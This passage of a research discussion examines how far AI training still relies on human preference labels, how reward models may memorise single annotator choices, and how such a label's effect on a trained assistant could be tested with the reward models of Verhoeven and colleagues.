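It is hard to tell from outside how much training in 2026 still relies on people comparing two answers, partly because of the lack of open preference data that Lambert describes. Zhu and Kang call training on checkable tasks a dominant paradigm but give no figures for its share.

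The research on overoptimization has largely moved away from human labels. Gao, Hong, Aouad and their colleagues all used a reward model as the judge, and *Chasing the Tail* used GPT-4.1. A single judge has one set of preferences, so these experiments can't show what happens when a policy learns from a label that records a minority value. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, but other models evaluated the results.

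If checkers, rubrics and AI judges take over more of the training, less of the assistant's behaviour will depend on individual human choices. What still does will probably involve tone, taste and values, which can't be checked against a correct answer. People also disagree most in these areas, and a lone label is hardest to interpret there. AI judges would make it easy to label a rare prompt many times, but ten labels from one judge mostly repeat the same opinion. A judge that learned from human comparisons could also pass on a label it had memorized to every model it helps to train.

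Researchers could test whether a memorized label changes the trained assistant with fairly little compute, starting with the 25 reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on each dataset. For a heavily memorized pair, they could sample several thousand new answers to the same prompt. They could then compare the top-scoring answers under the 20 models trained on the choices of the annotator who labelled the pair with those under the other five. If both groups give their highest scores to similar answers, the models have probably memorized little beyond the recorded pair. If the groups differ from each other more than the models within each group do, researchers could try related prompts, and then train policies with and without the single label. Each version would need several training runs, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed about new answers even when trained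 on identical labels.
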